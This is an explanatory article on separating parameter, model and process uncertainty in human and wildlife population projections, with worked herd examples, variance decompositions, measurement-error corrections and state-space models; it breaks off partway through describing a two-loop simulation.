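# Uncertainty in Population Projections: How to Separate Parameter, Model and Process Contributions

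## What a population projection is and why it can miss

A population projection is a calculation of how many people, animals or trees there will be in future years. It starts from a count of the population today and applies assumptions about births, deaths and migration. Government statistical offices publish national projections, usually by age and sex, which governments use to plan housing, schools, aged care and pensions. Wildlife managers and foresters do much the same calculation for deer herds, fish stocks and stands of timber.

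Population projections can change a great deal in a short time. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, world population has an 80% chance of peaking before the end of this century. A decade earlier, the estimate was around 30%. Fertility had meanwhile fallen faster than anticipated in some of the most populous countries, but that alone does not show what was wrong with the older estimate. Demographers may have had too little data to determine how fast fertility falls, used the wrong equations for the decline, or met a run of years that no equation could have predicted. Telling these explanations apart starts with the arithmetic of a projection.

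### The balancing equation and the cohort-component method

Every projection rests on an identity that demographers call the balancing equation. A population at a given moment is a stock, and the amounts that enter or leave it over a period are flows. Next year's stock equals this year's stock plus births and arrivals, minus deaths and departures:

P(t+1) = P(t) + B − D + I − E

A population changes from one year to the next according to P(t+1) = P(t) + B − D + I − E, where P is the population, t the year, B births, D deaths, I immigration and E emigration. Wilson and Rees (2021) apply this equation to Australia from mid-2019 to mid-2020 in *A brief guide to producing a national population projection*. Their calculation starts with a population of 25,365,745, adds 304,101 births, subtracts 166,974 deaths, adds 486,757 arrivals and subtracts 302,588 departures, which gives 25,687,041.

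For a past year the equation holds exactly, apart from counting errors. Uncertainty comes in once somebody has to supply next year's flows.

Births, deaths and migration depend heavily on age, since old people die at higher rates than young ones and only some ages have children. The cohort-component method therefore tracks each cohort (the people born in the same year) separately and calculates these components of change one at a time. Keilman and Mazzuco's *Introduction* (2020) to a book on demographic forecasting traces the method to Edwin Cannan in 1895. By the 1930s many statistical agencies had accepted it.

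A herd with two age groups shows the steps. It has 300 young animals, under one year old, and 700 adults. In one year, 55% of the young survive and become adults, and 80% of the adults survive. Adults give birth to 0.5 young each, and 80% of the newborns survive to the end of the year. During the year, 25 adults arrive from elsewhere and 10 leave.

| | Young | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
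| Survivors, now all adults | | 165 + 560 = 725 | 725 |
| Arrivals minus departures | | 25 − 10 = 15 | 15 |
| Newborns alive at year's end | 350 × 0.80 = 280 | | 280 |
| End of year | 280 | 740 | 1,020 |

The herd grows by 2% in the first year. With the same rates and the same migration, it grows by 3.6% in the second, to 296 young and 761 adults, or 1,057 in all. Growth is faster because the herd has more adults than it had a year before, and adults survive better and breed. A projection that ignored age and repeated the 2% would have reached only 1,040.

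National projections follow the same stages but track men and women separately, by single year of age up to 100 and over. Wilson and Rees also apply death and emigration rates to the average of the cohort's size at the start and end of the year, whereas the herd example applies them to the starting number.

### Projections, forecasts, variants and intervals

A projection gives the population that would follow if its stated assumptions held. A forecast is the projection its maker considers most likely. Zero migration for fifty years is a legitimate assumption for a projection, but a projection based on it would be a bad forecast for almost any country. The horizon of a projection or forecast is the number of years ahead it covers.

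Agencies often prefer the word "projection" because the future is uncertain. In *Dealing with uncertainty in population forecasting*, written for the Dutch statistical office, de Beer (2000) disagrees with this choice. He argues that users treat published projections as forecasts anyway and are less able than the agency to judge whether the assumptions are plausible. He recommends that agencies publish a forecast with a statement of how uncertain it is.

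Forecasters have traditionally expressed uncertainty with a high and a low variant on either side of the medium one, but nobody knows how likely the population is to end up between them. An 80% probability interval, by contrast, is a range that should contain the outcome with probability 80%. To get one, a forecaster typically simulates thousands of possible future paths of the population, called trajectories, and takes the range that contains the middle 80% of them.

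Variants can be much wider or narrower than such an interval. Suppose births, deaths and migration each add an independent, bell-shaped uncertainty to some future population, and that the 80% range for each is 100,000 people either way. A high variant that sets all three high at once lies 300,000 above the medium. The 80% range for the total is only about 173,000 either way, because all three are rarely high together, so the high and low variants enclose about 97% of outcomes. If the variants change only births, they lie 100,000 either side of the medium and enclose about 54%.

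Norway's official population variants span too wide a range. The statistical office's low and high variants put the 2060 population between 5.18 and 7.09 million, while Keilman (2023), in *Can We Rely on Projections of the Immigrant Population?*, found an 80% interval of 5.50 to 6.77 million. The high variant assumes high fertility, long life and high migration in every year, whereas in Keilman's simulations fertility, mortality and migration vary independently, and a year of high fertility can be followed by one of low fertility. For immigrants, the official 2060 range is about 2.4 times as wide as the 80% interval, but for the Norwegian-born children of immigrants the two nearly agree.

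The United Nations' traditional variants, which set fertility half a child per woman above or below the medium path, are too narrow for Burkina Faso. Alkema, Gerland and colleagues, in *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections*, put fertility there at 2.1 children per woman by the end of the century, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 3.0, which extends more than half a child in both directions. Their 80% interval for the population in 2100 runs from 41 to 126 million, much wider than the gap between the variants. They also report that the variants are too narrow for countries where women have three or more children on average, and too wide where fertility is lower.

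### Parameter, model and process uncertainty

An interval measures the total uncertainty. To learn where it comes from, return to the herd and its projected 1,020 animals.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of a model's constants, which are estimated from limited data. The 80% adult survival rate might come from tagging 100 adults and finding 80 alive a year later, which gives a standard error of four percentage points. If the true rate is 76%, 532 of the 700 adults survive rather than 560, and the herd shrinks to 992 instead of growing as projected.

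Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which equations describe the population. The projection of 1,040 for the second year contains this kind of error. It used a model without ages for a herd in which ages matter, and more data on the 2% would not have fixed it. The cohort-component method has a similar weakness. Keilman and Mazzuco call it a pure accounting approach, in which the size of a population does not affect its rates. In reality, crowding may eventually lower fertility or push people to leave, and governments whose populations shrink for decades are likely to try to raise the birth rate. A projection that leaves out such responses may be fairly accurate over ten years but poor over eighty.

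Process uncertainty is the spread in the outcome that would remain if the model and its parameters were known exactly. Suppose the average survival rate really is 80%, but a hard winter cuts it to 70% this year. A herd of 700 adults then loses 70 more than projected, though the projection contained no mistake. This is environmental randomness, in which good and bad years shift the rates of all animals together. Demographic randomness is chance in individual births and deaths. Even with survival at exactly 80%, the number of survivors among 700 adults varies with a standard deviation of about 11. Relative to the number of survivors, this variation shrinks from roughly 2% in a herd of this size to 0.2% in one a hundred times larger, whereas the hard winter kills an extra 10% of the adults regardless of herd size.

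The threefold division is old in demography. De Beer reports a 1990 list by the demographer Juha Alho that includes a misspecified model, errors in parameter estimates, random variation and, as a fourth source, errors of expert judgment. Judgment is hard to fit into the threefold division because an expert's target for fertility in 2050 stands in for a parameter, while the choice to use a target at all is closer to a choice of model.

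### Errors that some authors list separately

Longer lists exist. Keilman's, from 1990, has seven entries, and several of them concern the data or the world outside the model.

Measurement error is the difference between a count and the true stock, so it affects the data but not the population itself. Many people leave Norway without telling the authorities and stay in the population register until an official removes them. Such removals made up 26% of all recorded emigrations between 2004 and 2013, and Keilman estimates that the figures for immigrants are a few per cent too high as a result. Where a country has no register, the error can be far larger and has to be estimated. *Population and fertility by age and sex for 195 countries and territories*, part of the Global Burden of Disease project, accounts for uncertainty about how complete each census was and for errors that arise between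 censuses. To estimate the errors between censuses, the researchers withheld data and measured how far their estimates differed from it.

An error in the latest count creates starting-stock uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the population's size and structure when the projection begins. If the herd really has 950 animals in the same proportions, the projection starts about 5% too high and, when growth is a percentage of the stock, stays about 5% too high at every horizon. That is a large share of the error in next year's figure but usually a small share of the error in thirty years. The United Nations' probabilistic projections leave this uncertainty out but include uncertainty about past fertility.

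The labels for types of uncertainty vary between fields. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Ecosystem Modeling*, a review for ecologists, groups uncertainty about initial conditions with internal variability, because two nearly identical starting points in a chaotic system can lead to very different outcomes. It lists errors in the input data separately, because averaging models does not correct errors they share from using the same faulty dataset.

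Outside drivers, such as the economy or immigration law, also affect the population, but the model takes them as given. Migration to a country in 2040 may depend on who wins an election in 2036. Forecasters often write scenarios instead of assigning probabilities to such things. Each scenario is an internally consistent picture of one possible future. De Beer points out that scenarios usually differ only in the future values of the drivers. They share the same assumptions about how the drivers affect births, deaths and migration, so a set of scenarios can cover a wide range of outcomes and still leave out most of the uncertainty about the model.

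De Beer also considers data errors small in countries with good registers. He thinks the most important source of error is misjudging future fertility, mortality and migration, including sudden shifts after a war or a change in the law. How to classify that error depends on the projection's design. If the projection fixes future fertility at 1.7 children per woman, a fall to 1.4 is a wrong input, but if the model lets fertility vary randomly, the same fall is process uncertainty.

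### The law of total variance

Dividing the uncertainty calls for a measure whose parts add up. Standard deviations do not add. Variances, which are squared standard deviations, do, under a rule called the law of total variance: the total variance equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group means. With Y for the outcome and X for the group, the two-level rule is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

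where E stands for an average and the bar means "given".

Suppose the herd's survival rate is unknown but equally likely to be low or high, and good and bad weather are also equally likely. If survival is low, the herd ends the year at 930 or 1,030, depending on the weather. If it is high, the herd ends at 1,030 or 1,090. The low-survival outcomes have a mean of 980 and a variance of 50² = 2,500, and the high-survival outcomes have a mean of 1,060 and a variance of 30² = 900. The average of these variances, 1,700, is the process contribution, because it comes from weather with the survival rate held fixed. The two means each lie 40 from the overall mean of 1,020, so their variance is 1,600, which is the parameter contribution. The total variance is 3,300.

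The four outcomes confirm this. Their differences from the mean of 1,020 are −90, 10, 10 and 70, so the variance, the average of their squares, is 3,300. About 52% of the variance comes from process variation and 48% from parameter uncertainty. The standard deviations of these two parts are 41 and 40, but the total standard deviation is 57, not their sum of 81.

X can be any unknown that sorts the outcomes into groups, including the choice of model. Bijak and Bryant (2016), in *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes*, describe methods that treat the model as unknown and give each candidate a probability based on the data. When models, parameters and chance all contribute uncertainty, the rule extends to three levels.

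### The example stock

The herd with two age groups is too complicated for the calculations that a full separation needs. The example stock is a simpler population of 1,000 animals, described only by its total growth, without ages or migration. Each year the logarithm of the stock changes by an independent random amount with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Both numbers are estimates from 20 yearly growth rates. In roughly two years out of three, the change in the stock is between an 8% decline and a 13% increase.

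Population growth is multiplicative. A herd that grows by 10% and then shrinks by 10% ends at 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 of its original size. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the log of the stock after ten years is the log of 1,000 plus ten yearly changes in the log. The variances of independent changes also add. Over ten years, the log changes by 0.2 on average, with a variance of 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.32.

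Converted from logarithms back to numbers of animals, with normally distributed yearly changes, the median outcome after ten years is 1,000 × e^0.2, or about 1,220, and the middle 80% of outcomes runs from about 810 to 1,830. This range includes only process uncertainty, because it treats 0.02 and 0.10 as exactly right. The range is lopsided, and the average outcome, about 1,280, is higher than the median. Keilman ran into this easily overlooked gap in the Norwegian work, where he simulated population shares on a logarithmic scale and converted them back. For many groups, the simulated averages were far from the official figures he had centred the simulations on, and he had to rescale the results.

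The setup also assumes that each year's change starts from wherever the last year left the herd, so a bad winter lowers the whole future path. A modeller could instead assume that the herd returns to a fixed trend line after every shock, and the spread around the line would then stay at 0.10 however long the horizon. De Beer notes that uncertainty is much wider when shocks are permanent, and he attributes the difference to the assumption, since fitting a fixed trend presupposes that the trend is stable. Twenty growth rates may well be too few to show which assumption is right.

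### Why the split matters

Two projections with equally wide intervals can call for different responses, depending on the source of the uncertainty. *Eight quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* illustrates this with clutch size, the number of eggs a bird lays at one time. Better measurement reduces uncertainty about the average clutch when the cause is poor observation, but it only gives a more accurate description of chance variation among individual birds.

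In the example herd, the mean growth of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.10/√20, about 0.022. Zero growth lies less than one standard error below the estimate, so the data are consistent with a slow decline. Eighty years of growth rates instead of 20 would halve the standard error. Better theory could reduce the model uncertainty, for instance by establishing whether crowding slows growth once the herd passes 1,500. The yearly scatter of 0.10 would remain even with more data and better theory.

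The amount of scatter depends on the model. If hard winters cause much of it, a modeller can add a measure of winter severity to the equation, and part of what looked like chance becomes a known effect. But to project the population ten years ahead with the new model, she needs to know how severe the next ten winters will be. Climate scientists face the same limit. *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction* notes that starting a model from the current state of the climate may reduce near-term uncertainty from natural variability, but that some uncertainty will always remain, however good the models become.

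## Estimating process uncertainty without counting measurement error

The example stock's yearly standard deviation of 0.10 comes from 20 yearly growth rates. In practice those rates would come from counts, which are never exact. Counting errors add variation to the growth rates, as hard winters do, but they do not affect the animals, so a projection should exclude that variation. The real fluctuations combine environmental and demographic randomness.

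### Environmental and demographic randomness

Each animal contributes to next year's stock: one if it survives, plus the number of its young that survive. The growth factor of the whole stock is the average of these contributions. Environmental randomness shifts every contribution together and gives this average a variance of s_e², whatever the size of the stock. Demographic randomness makes contributions differ from animal to animal, with variance s_d², so it gives the average over N animals a variance of s_d²/N. When growth is slow, taking logarithms changes little, and

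Var(yearly log growth) ≈ s_e² + s_d²/N

In the herd with two age groups, an adult survives the year with probability 0.8, which has a variance of 0.16. If no adult has more than one young a year, the probability that an adult has a young still alive at the end of the year is 0.4, which adds 0.24. So s_d² is about 0.4 for those adults. It could easily reach 1 for a small bird that lays six eggs and often loses the whole nest.

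If s_e² = 0.01 and s_d² = 1, the environmental and demographic parts of the variance are both 0.01 at N = 100. The demographic part is 0.001 at N = 1,000 and 0.04 at N = 25, while the environmental part stays at 0.01. If the example stock had an s_d² of 1, about 0.001 of its yearly variance of 0.010 would be demographic. If the stock then fell to 100 animals, its yearly variance would rise to 0.019, and a projection that kept 0.010 throughout would understate the risk just as it became serious.

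To estimate s_d², a biologist needs individual records that show how much survival and breeding differed among animals in the same year. She can then subtract s_d²/N from the total variance to get s_e². Without such records, she could only look for larger swings in years when the stock was small, which is a weak signal unless N has varied widely.

In *Partitioning variance in population growth for models with environmental and demographic stochasticity*, Knape, Paquet and colleagues (2023) used individual records of northern wheatears, a migratory songbird, near Uppsala in Sweden, covering 26 years and about 50 to 120 breeding males a year. They calculated the growth expected from each year's survival, breeding and immigration rates, and attributed the difference between expected and actual growth to demographic stochasticity. This difference accounted for about 56% of the variance in growth,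 with a 95% interval from 31% to 82%. With 80 males, a share of 56% means that s_d² is roughly 100 times s_e², the same ratio as in the illustration above, and the interval allows ratios from about 35 to 365.

### What measurement error does to observed growth

Suppose the example stock's counts have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the log scale, or about 5%. The observed growth from one year to the next is the true growth, plus this year's count error, minus last year's. Each error has a variance of 0.0025, so the observed variance is

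0.010 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.015

Counting measurement error as process variation makes the yearly standard deviation appear to be 0.12 instead of 0.10. Because process variance adds up over the years, this mistake widens the ten-year 80% range from 810–1,830 animals to about 740–2,010.

Count errors do not add up in this way. If the true stock is 1,000 for three years and the middle count is 1,050, the overcount raises the first observed log growth rate to +0.049 and lowers the next to −0.049. Over ten years, only errors in the first and last counts affect the observed change, so its variance is 0.105, not 0.15.

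The same count error enters neighbouring estimated growth rates with opposite signs, which gives them a covariance of −0.0025. True growth rates in the example stock are independent from year to year, so this covariance comes entirely from count error.

### The covariance correction

That covariance offers a way to remove the error without knowing how good the counts are. Write q for the process variance and m for the variance of the count error. The observed variance V and the covariance C between neighbouring growth rates are

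V = q + 2m and C = −m

Adding twice the covariance to the variance cancels m:

q = V + 2C = 0.015 − 0.005 = 0.010

McNamara and Harding (2004), in *Measurement error and estimates of population extinction risk*, showed that the inflated variance and the negative correlation exactly offset each other when an analyst includes both. They recommended routinely including the correlation between years in estimates of extinction risk.

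The correction extends to populations whose good and bad years come in runs. Runs make neighbouring growth rates positively correlated and widen the long-term spread, so the sum should also include covariances at longer gaps. Hakoyama (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*, estimates this total, called the long-run variance, with a standard method from econometrics that gives less weight to covariances between more distant years. This weighting leaves some of the count error in the estimate. With only neighbouring years, the method counts their covariance at half weight and removes half the count error, which would give an estimate of 0.0125 for the example stock. Including gaps of up to four years raises that weight to 0.8 and lowers the estimate to 0.011, but adds three more covariances to estimate.

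In Hakoyama's simulations, when count error was about as large as environmental variation, the correction removed most of the bias in the typical estimate. The confidence intervals still widened, and they contained the true value less often as the error grew.

C is hard to estimate from a short series. For nearly independent growth rates, the standard error of the covariance is about V/√n, where n is the number of rates. With 20 rates it is 0.015/√20, or about 0.0034, which is larger than the covariance of 0.0025. In roughly a quarter of such series, the estimated covariance would be positive, and the correction would raise the estimated process variance. The formula also doubles the covariance, and so doubles its error. It would take about 145 yearly growth rates for the covariance to reach twice its standard error. The two Japanese eel harvest series that Hakoyama analysed run for 64 years,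 which is long for wildlife monitoring, but a series of that length would still have a standard error of 0.0019 for a stock like the example.

### State-space models

Ecologists more often use a state-space model, which consists of an equation for the true stock and an equation for the counts. With x for the log of the true stock and y for the log of the count, the example stock has

Process equation: x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.02 + shock, with shock variance 0.010

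Observation equation: y(t) = x(t) + count error, with error variance 0.0025

The true population stock x is not observed directly. The standard way to infer it is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting the stock and correcting the prediction with the next count.

Suppose the first count is 1,000, and count error gives the log of the true stock a variance of 0.0025. The process equation predicts a stock of 1,020 next year, and the shock raises the variance to 0.0125. Adding the error in the next count gives that count a variance of 0.0125 + 0.0025 = 0.015 around the prediction. Suppose it comes in at 1,130, about 0.10 above the prediction on the log scale. Five sixths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the stock and one sixth from count error, so the filter moves the estimate five sixths of the way from the prediction to the count, to about 1,111. The variance falls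 to 0.0021, and the next year's prediction starts from there.

The filter also produces the probability density of each count, given the earlier counts. The product of these densities is the likelihood, which measures how well the assumed values of growth, process variance and count error fit the whole series. The analyst recalculates the likelihood for other values and keeps those that maximize it or, in a Bayesian analysis, combines the likelihood with prior beliefs.

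If the process variance and the count error variance were both 0.005, the second count would again scatter around its prediction with variance 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.015. The two sets of values can be distinguished only by how strongly an unexpected change in one year tends to reverse in the next, which is measured by the covariance between neighbouring growth rates. This covariance is −0.005 here and −0.0025 in the earlier case, a difference smaller than the standard error of 0.0034. A state-space model is more flexible than the covariance correction, but it relies on the same evidence. For the example stock and 20 growth rates, the theoretical standard error of the process variance is about 0.0062 with a state-space model and 0.0065 with the covariance correction.

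Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, measured how often this goes wrong. They simulated series of 100 observations from a simple model in which the true state keeps 70% of its deviation from an average each year. The measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the process standard deviation ranged from 0.01 to 1, with 200 series for each value. In 29.6% of the simulations, the error in the estimated states was at least 1.5 times what it would have been if the analyst had known the parameters. Many estimates of measurement error were near zero, so the estimated states followed the observations and all the scatter was counted as process variance.

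The failures were most common when measurement error exceeded process variation, which is when people most need a state-space model. Series of 500 observations reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Estimates from a Bayesian program no longer piled up at zero, but they were still biased, which may be worse because nothing looks wrong. The problem was milder but still present when the state had no tendency to return to an average, as in the example stock.

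A population's tendency to return to its usual size makes real fluctuations look like miscounts. If crowding pulls a herd back to its usual size within a year, a real surge and an overcount both produce one high count followed by a normal one. *Estimability of density dependence in models of time series data* (Knape, 2008) shows that, for some parameter values, the data cannot determine the strength of density dependence (the effect of a population's size on its own growth), the process variance and the measurement variance when all three are unknown. When density dependence pulled a population back towards its usual size, stronger density dependence was harder to estimate.

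Estimation can fail because the data series is too short or because the model's parameters could not be determined even with unlimited data. Barraquand and Gibaud (2025), in *Identifiability of linear stochastic state-space models with application to ecology*, used algebra to distinguish these causes. They reduced each model to the quantities that could be learned from an infinitely long series, then checked whether those quantities determine every parameter. They do for the model that Auger-Méthé and colleagues simulated, so the failures there come from series that are too short or vary too little.

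An exception arises when process shocks and count errors are correlated, as can happen when bad weather both slows a population's growth and makes the animals harder to see. Barraquand and Gibaud added a covariance between the two, which gave the model four unknowns, but the data could determine only three combinations of them, so more years of the same counts would not separate all four.

The example stock has no density dependence, so it avoids part of this problem. Suppose its shocks and count errors have a correlation of 0.5. The observed variance rises to 0.020 and the neighbouring covariance falls to −0.005, so V + 2C still equals 0.010. Subtracting the known count error from the observed variance would give 0.015, which is 50% more than the true value.

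### Repeated counts and known survey error

If the series itself holds too little information about count error, a survey team can measure the error separately by counting the example stock twice in each of the 21 years behind the 20 growth rates. The true stock is the same for both counts in a year, so half the average squared difference between them estimates the error variance of 0.0025. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.0008, compared with 0.0034 for the estimate from the covariance. Averaging the two counts also halves the error variance.

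The table compares the ways of estimating the example stock's process variance from 20 growth rates. The figures come from large-sample formulas for independent, normally distributed errors, so the last digits are approximate. The last column combines bias and standard error to give the typical size of an estimate's error.

| Data and method | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
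| Exact counts | 0.010 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Two counts a year, error subtracted | 0.010 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 |
| One count a year, known error subtracted | 0.010 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| One count a year, covariance correction | 0.010 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 |
| One count a year, error ignored | 0.015 | 0.0049 | 0.0070 |

With 20 years of single counts, the covariance correction is barely better than no correction, because it replaces a bias with noise of about the same size. Counting twice a year removes most of this error. Even exact counts would leave a standard error of about a third of the estimate, because 20 years is a small sample of good and bad years.

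In the simulations, knowing the measurement error made estimates more reliable. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues set it to its true value, the share of badly estimated series fell from 29.6% to 5.0%. Knape's identifiability problem also disappeared, but he assumed that the analyst knows the measurement error variance correctly, and he warned that estimates of it are themselves uncertain.

Repeating a count also doesn't reveal any error that both counts share. If rain keeps half the herd under the trees all week, Monday's and Thursday's counts will agree and both will be too low. Counting in different weather or by a different method reveals more than counting again under the same conditions.

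Where a second count is impossible, a modeller can sometimes pool information. Auger-Méthé and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to separate the own movement of 15 polar bears from the drift of the sea ice. For three of the bears, the estimated error in the ice data was almost zero, although they had used the same ice as the others. Assuming one common error for all 15 would be sensible and leave fewer values to estimate. Auger-Méthé and colleagues also recommend plotting the likelihood across a range of values for each parameter. A flat curve, or one with two peaks, is a sign that the single best estimate means little.

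### Removing sampling variance from survival estimates

Marked animals avoid the need to infer everything from total counts. A biologist who tags adults every year can estimate survival directly, but part of the variation between her yearly estimates still comes from the size of the sample. Link and Nichols stressed the need to remove this sampling variance from studies of population size in 1994, and Gould and Nichols applied the idea to survival rates in 1998. The reasoning is the law of total variance again. The variance of the yearly estimates equals the variance of the true rates plus the average sampling variance, so

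process variance ≈ variance of the yearly estimates − average squared standard error

Suppose true adult survival averages 80% and varies between years with a standard deviation of five percentage points, a variance of 0.0025. If researchers follow 100 tagged adults each year and find every survivor, each yearly estimate has a sampling variance of about 0.0016. The estimates will then have a total variance of about 0.0041, or a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Subtracting the sampling variance recovers the true 0.0025. Using 6.4 points in a projection would overstate the process variance by more than 60%.

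The subtraction also removes the variation from chance deaths among the tagged animals, leaving only environmental randomness. A projection for a herd of 700 adults therefore has to add demographic randomness back, with a variance of 0.16/700, or about 0.0002, compared with 0.0016 for a sample of 100.

When biologists fail to find some of the living animals, the errors in neighbouring years' estimates become correlated, and the subtraction has to include those covariances. Short studies also give imprecise results. With ten yearly estimates, the process variance of 0.0025 in this example has a standard error of about 0.0019. When the subtraction gives a negative number, analysts usually report zero, but this does not prove that survival was constant.

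### Dividing past growth among its causes

Survival is only one of the rates that drive growth, and an analyst with estimates of several can calculate how much each contributed to past fluctuations. Knape and colleagues did this for the environmental variation in the wheatears' growth. They approximated growth as a linear function of each rate, so a rate contributed more if it varied more or if growth was more sensitive to it. They divided the shared contribution equally when two rates varied together. The approximation understated the environmental variance by only 1% on average.

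Most of the environmental variation came from survival in the first year of life, with a smaller part from the survival of older males. Weather accounted for about half of the environmental variation, and the other half was year-to-year variation that no measured factor explained. Immigration contributed little, but the researchers had no direct data on it and chose priors that shrink unsupported variation towards zero.

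Age structure contributed almost nothing in the wheatears, but it can matter elsewhere. The herd with two age groups grew by 2% one year and 3.6% the next with identical rates, because its share of adults had risen. Hernández, Jaggi and colleagues (2026), in *A robust method for quantifying the contribution of transient dynamics*, separate such effects exactly by writing each year's growth as the long-term average plus three deviations: unusual rates acting on the average age or stage structure, average rates acting on an unusual structure, and unusual rates acting on an unusual structure. The variance of growth is then the sum of the three deviations' variances plus twice their covariances.

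They applied the method to published yearly rates for four species. For each species, they simulated at least 500 histories by drawing years at random, and ran each history for 100 generations before measuring growth.

| Population | Years of rates | Generation time (years) | Source of variation in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orcas, Northeast Pacific | 24 | 32 | Almost entirely vital rates |
| Baneberry, Sweden | 6 | 17 | About half vital rates, half structure |
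| Scrub mint, Florida | 9 | 16 | Vital rates and structure, with about 8% from interactions |
| Ground squirrels, Colorado | 18 | 1 | Vital rates only |

Hernández and colleagues had expected structure to matter most in long-lived species, where the effects of past good and bad years last longest. The plants fit that expectation, but the orcas did not, because their survival and breeding varied so little that their age structure hardly changed. The total variance in orca growth was only 0.0013.

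The baneberry result deserves some caution because it depends on only six years of estimates, and seed production varied greatly between those years. The calculation treats each year's estimated rates as the true rates, so any sampling error not already subtracted appears as variation in vital rates, and some of it carries over into the simulated structure.

Variation in growth caused by age structure is partly predictable, unlike a new random shock. A biologist who knows this year's mix of young and old can predict part of next year's unusual growth. If she uses a model without ages, the process variance will include that predictable change.

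### Whether process uncertainty depends on the model

One objection to the whole exercise is that, if a better model can turn process variance into explained change, "process uncertainty" may just measure what the modeller left out. A well-known textbook definition supports this. According to *Process and observation uncertainty explained with R* (R is my friend, 2014), Hilborn and Mangel's *The Ecological Detective* defines process uncertainty as real variation that a model does not describe.

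In the wheatear study, weather covariates explained about half of the environmental variation. How much variation was attributed to each source also depended on a seemingly minor modeling choice. In their main model, Knape and colleagues assumed that nests fail as a whole. When they assumed instead that chicks die one by one, survival in the nest became a large source of variation in population growth, and first-year survival became a smaller one. The data could not clearly distinguish the two models.

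The objection is right that a population's process variance depends on the model, but the number is not arbitrary. Once the equations and the information available at the start are fixed, the process variance is the variance of outcomes with the parameters held constant, and the law of total variance gives it a definite value. Suppose winter severity explains half of the example stock's yearly variance. A model without winter has a process variance of 0.010. A model with winter has 0.005 from the remaining shocks and, if nobody can forecast the winters, another 0.005 from the winters, so both models give the same total for next year's growth. The total falls only if someone can forecast the winter. A forecast that captured half of the variance in winter severity would reduce it to 0.0075.

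So two analysts can report different process variances for the same herd and both be right, provided each states which model they used. Noise can also reduce the variation a population would show without it. Kortessis, Ponciano and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing environmental fluctuations can dampen variability of endogenously cycling populations*, studied populations that overshoot and crash because of their own crowding. In one of their simulated examples, the population without noise alternates between 50 and 150, a variance of 2,500. Random shocks occasionally push it close to a balance point at 100, where it stays for a while before the cycle resumes. If it spent a quarter of its years near 100, the variance would drop to about 1,900.

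Kortessis and colleagues therefore include an interaction term that can be negative, and they found that it reduced the variance in fitted models of both laboratory flour beetles and Canadian lynx. Their variance describes fluctuations over time, but a forecaster needs the spread of possible outcomes in a given future year. Someone who knows the model and this year's stock of 50 can predict next year's 150 exactly only if there is no noise. Noise that reduces the population's long-run fluctuations therefore still makes its next few years harder to predict.

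## Measuring the effect of uncertain parameters

The 80% range of 810 to 1,830 animals after ten years is calculated as if the example stock's mean growth were exactly 0.02. That mean is estimated from 20 yearly growth rates, and another 20 years would have given a somewhat different estimate. To include this uncertainty, an analyst works out which values of the mean are plausible given the data and projects the population using many of them.

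### Standard errors, bootstraps and posterior distributions

The simplest measure of a parameter's uncertainty is its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. For the mean of T independent growth rates with yearly standard deviation s, the standard error is s/√T, or 0.022 for the example stock. The standard deviation s is also an estimate, and its standard error is about s/√(2(T − 1)), or 0.016. If the growth rates are normally distributed, the errors in these two estimates are independent.

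Models with many survival and birth rates rarely have such simple formulas, so analysts often use a bootstrap. They draw 20 years at random from the 20 observed ones, allowing repeats, and estimate the parameters again. After thousands of repetitions, the scatter of the new estimates approximates the error in the original. In a parametric bootstrap, they simulate new 20-year records from the fitted model instead of reusing the observed years. If no catastrophic winter occurred in those 20 years, none will appear in the resampled records, and simulating from the fitted model can't supply the missing information.

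A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior belief to give a posterior distribution, which assigns probabilities to parameter values. With a vague prior, the posterior for the example stock's mean growth is close to a normal distribution around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.022. Suppose that studies of similar herds found that mean growth averages about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between herds. Using this as the prior lowers the estimate to 0.009 and its standard deviation to 0.015. Reaching that precision from this herd alone would take 45 years of growth rates, but the added precision is justified only if the herd resembles the others.

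### Why correlations between parameters matter

Parameters estimated from the same data often have correlated errors. Suppose the yearly growth of a herd depends on rainfall, as growth = a + b × rainfall, and that rainfall averages 1,000 mm a year with a standard deviation of 100 mm. A biologist fits the line to 20 years of data, with a residual standard deviation of 0.10. The intercept a is the growth in a year without any rain, far outside the data, and its standard error is 0.22. The slope b, per 1,000 mm of rain, has the same standard error. The estimate of growth in a year of average rainfall, however, has a standard error of only 0.022. A fitted line that is too steep tends to have an intercept that is too low, so the two errors, whose correlation is −0.995, nearly cancel.

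If the biologist drew a and b independently, the standard deviation of growth in an average year would be 0.32, about 14 times too large. Most of the simulated herds would grow explosively or die out.

Ignoring a positive correlation between errors makes the interval too narrow. Lee and Carter, who introduced a widely used model of US mortality in 1992, discussed this in a reply to critics, published with a comment by Alho (1992) in *Modeling and Forecasting U.S. Mortality*. Life expectancy depends on the death rates at all ages, so an analyst who forecasts each rate separately needs the covariances between the errors to calculate its interval. Suppose errors at 20 ages each shift life expectancy by 0.1 years. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.45 years. If medical progress is slower than expected at every age, the errors all have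 the same sign and add up to 2 years.

Analysts should draw parameters as complete sets. A bootstrap does this if it resamples whole years, so that survival and births from the same year stay together. A posterior sample usually comes as a table with one parameter per column, and the analyst should draw whole rows from it. Drawing each column separately, or using only the published standard errors, discards the correlations between parameters.

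### The two-loop simulation

For the example stock, the simulation has an outer loop over parameter values and an inner loop over years:

1. Draw a mean growth rate from a normal distribution with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.022.
2. Start 100 trajectories at 1,000 animals. In each one, add the drawn mean growth plus a new random shock, with standard deviation 0.10, to the log of the stock every year.
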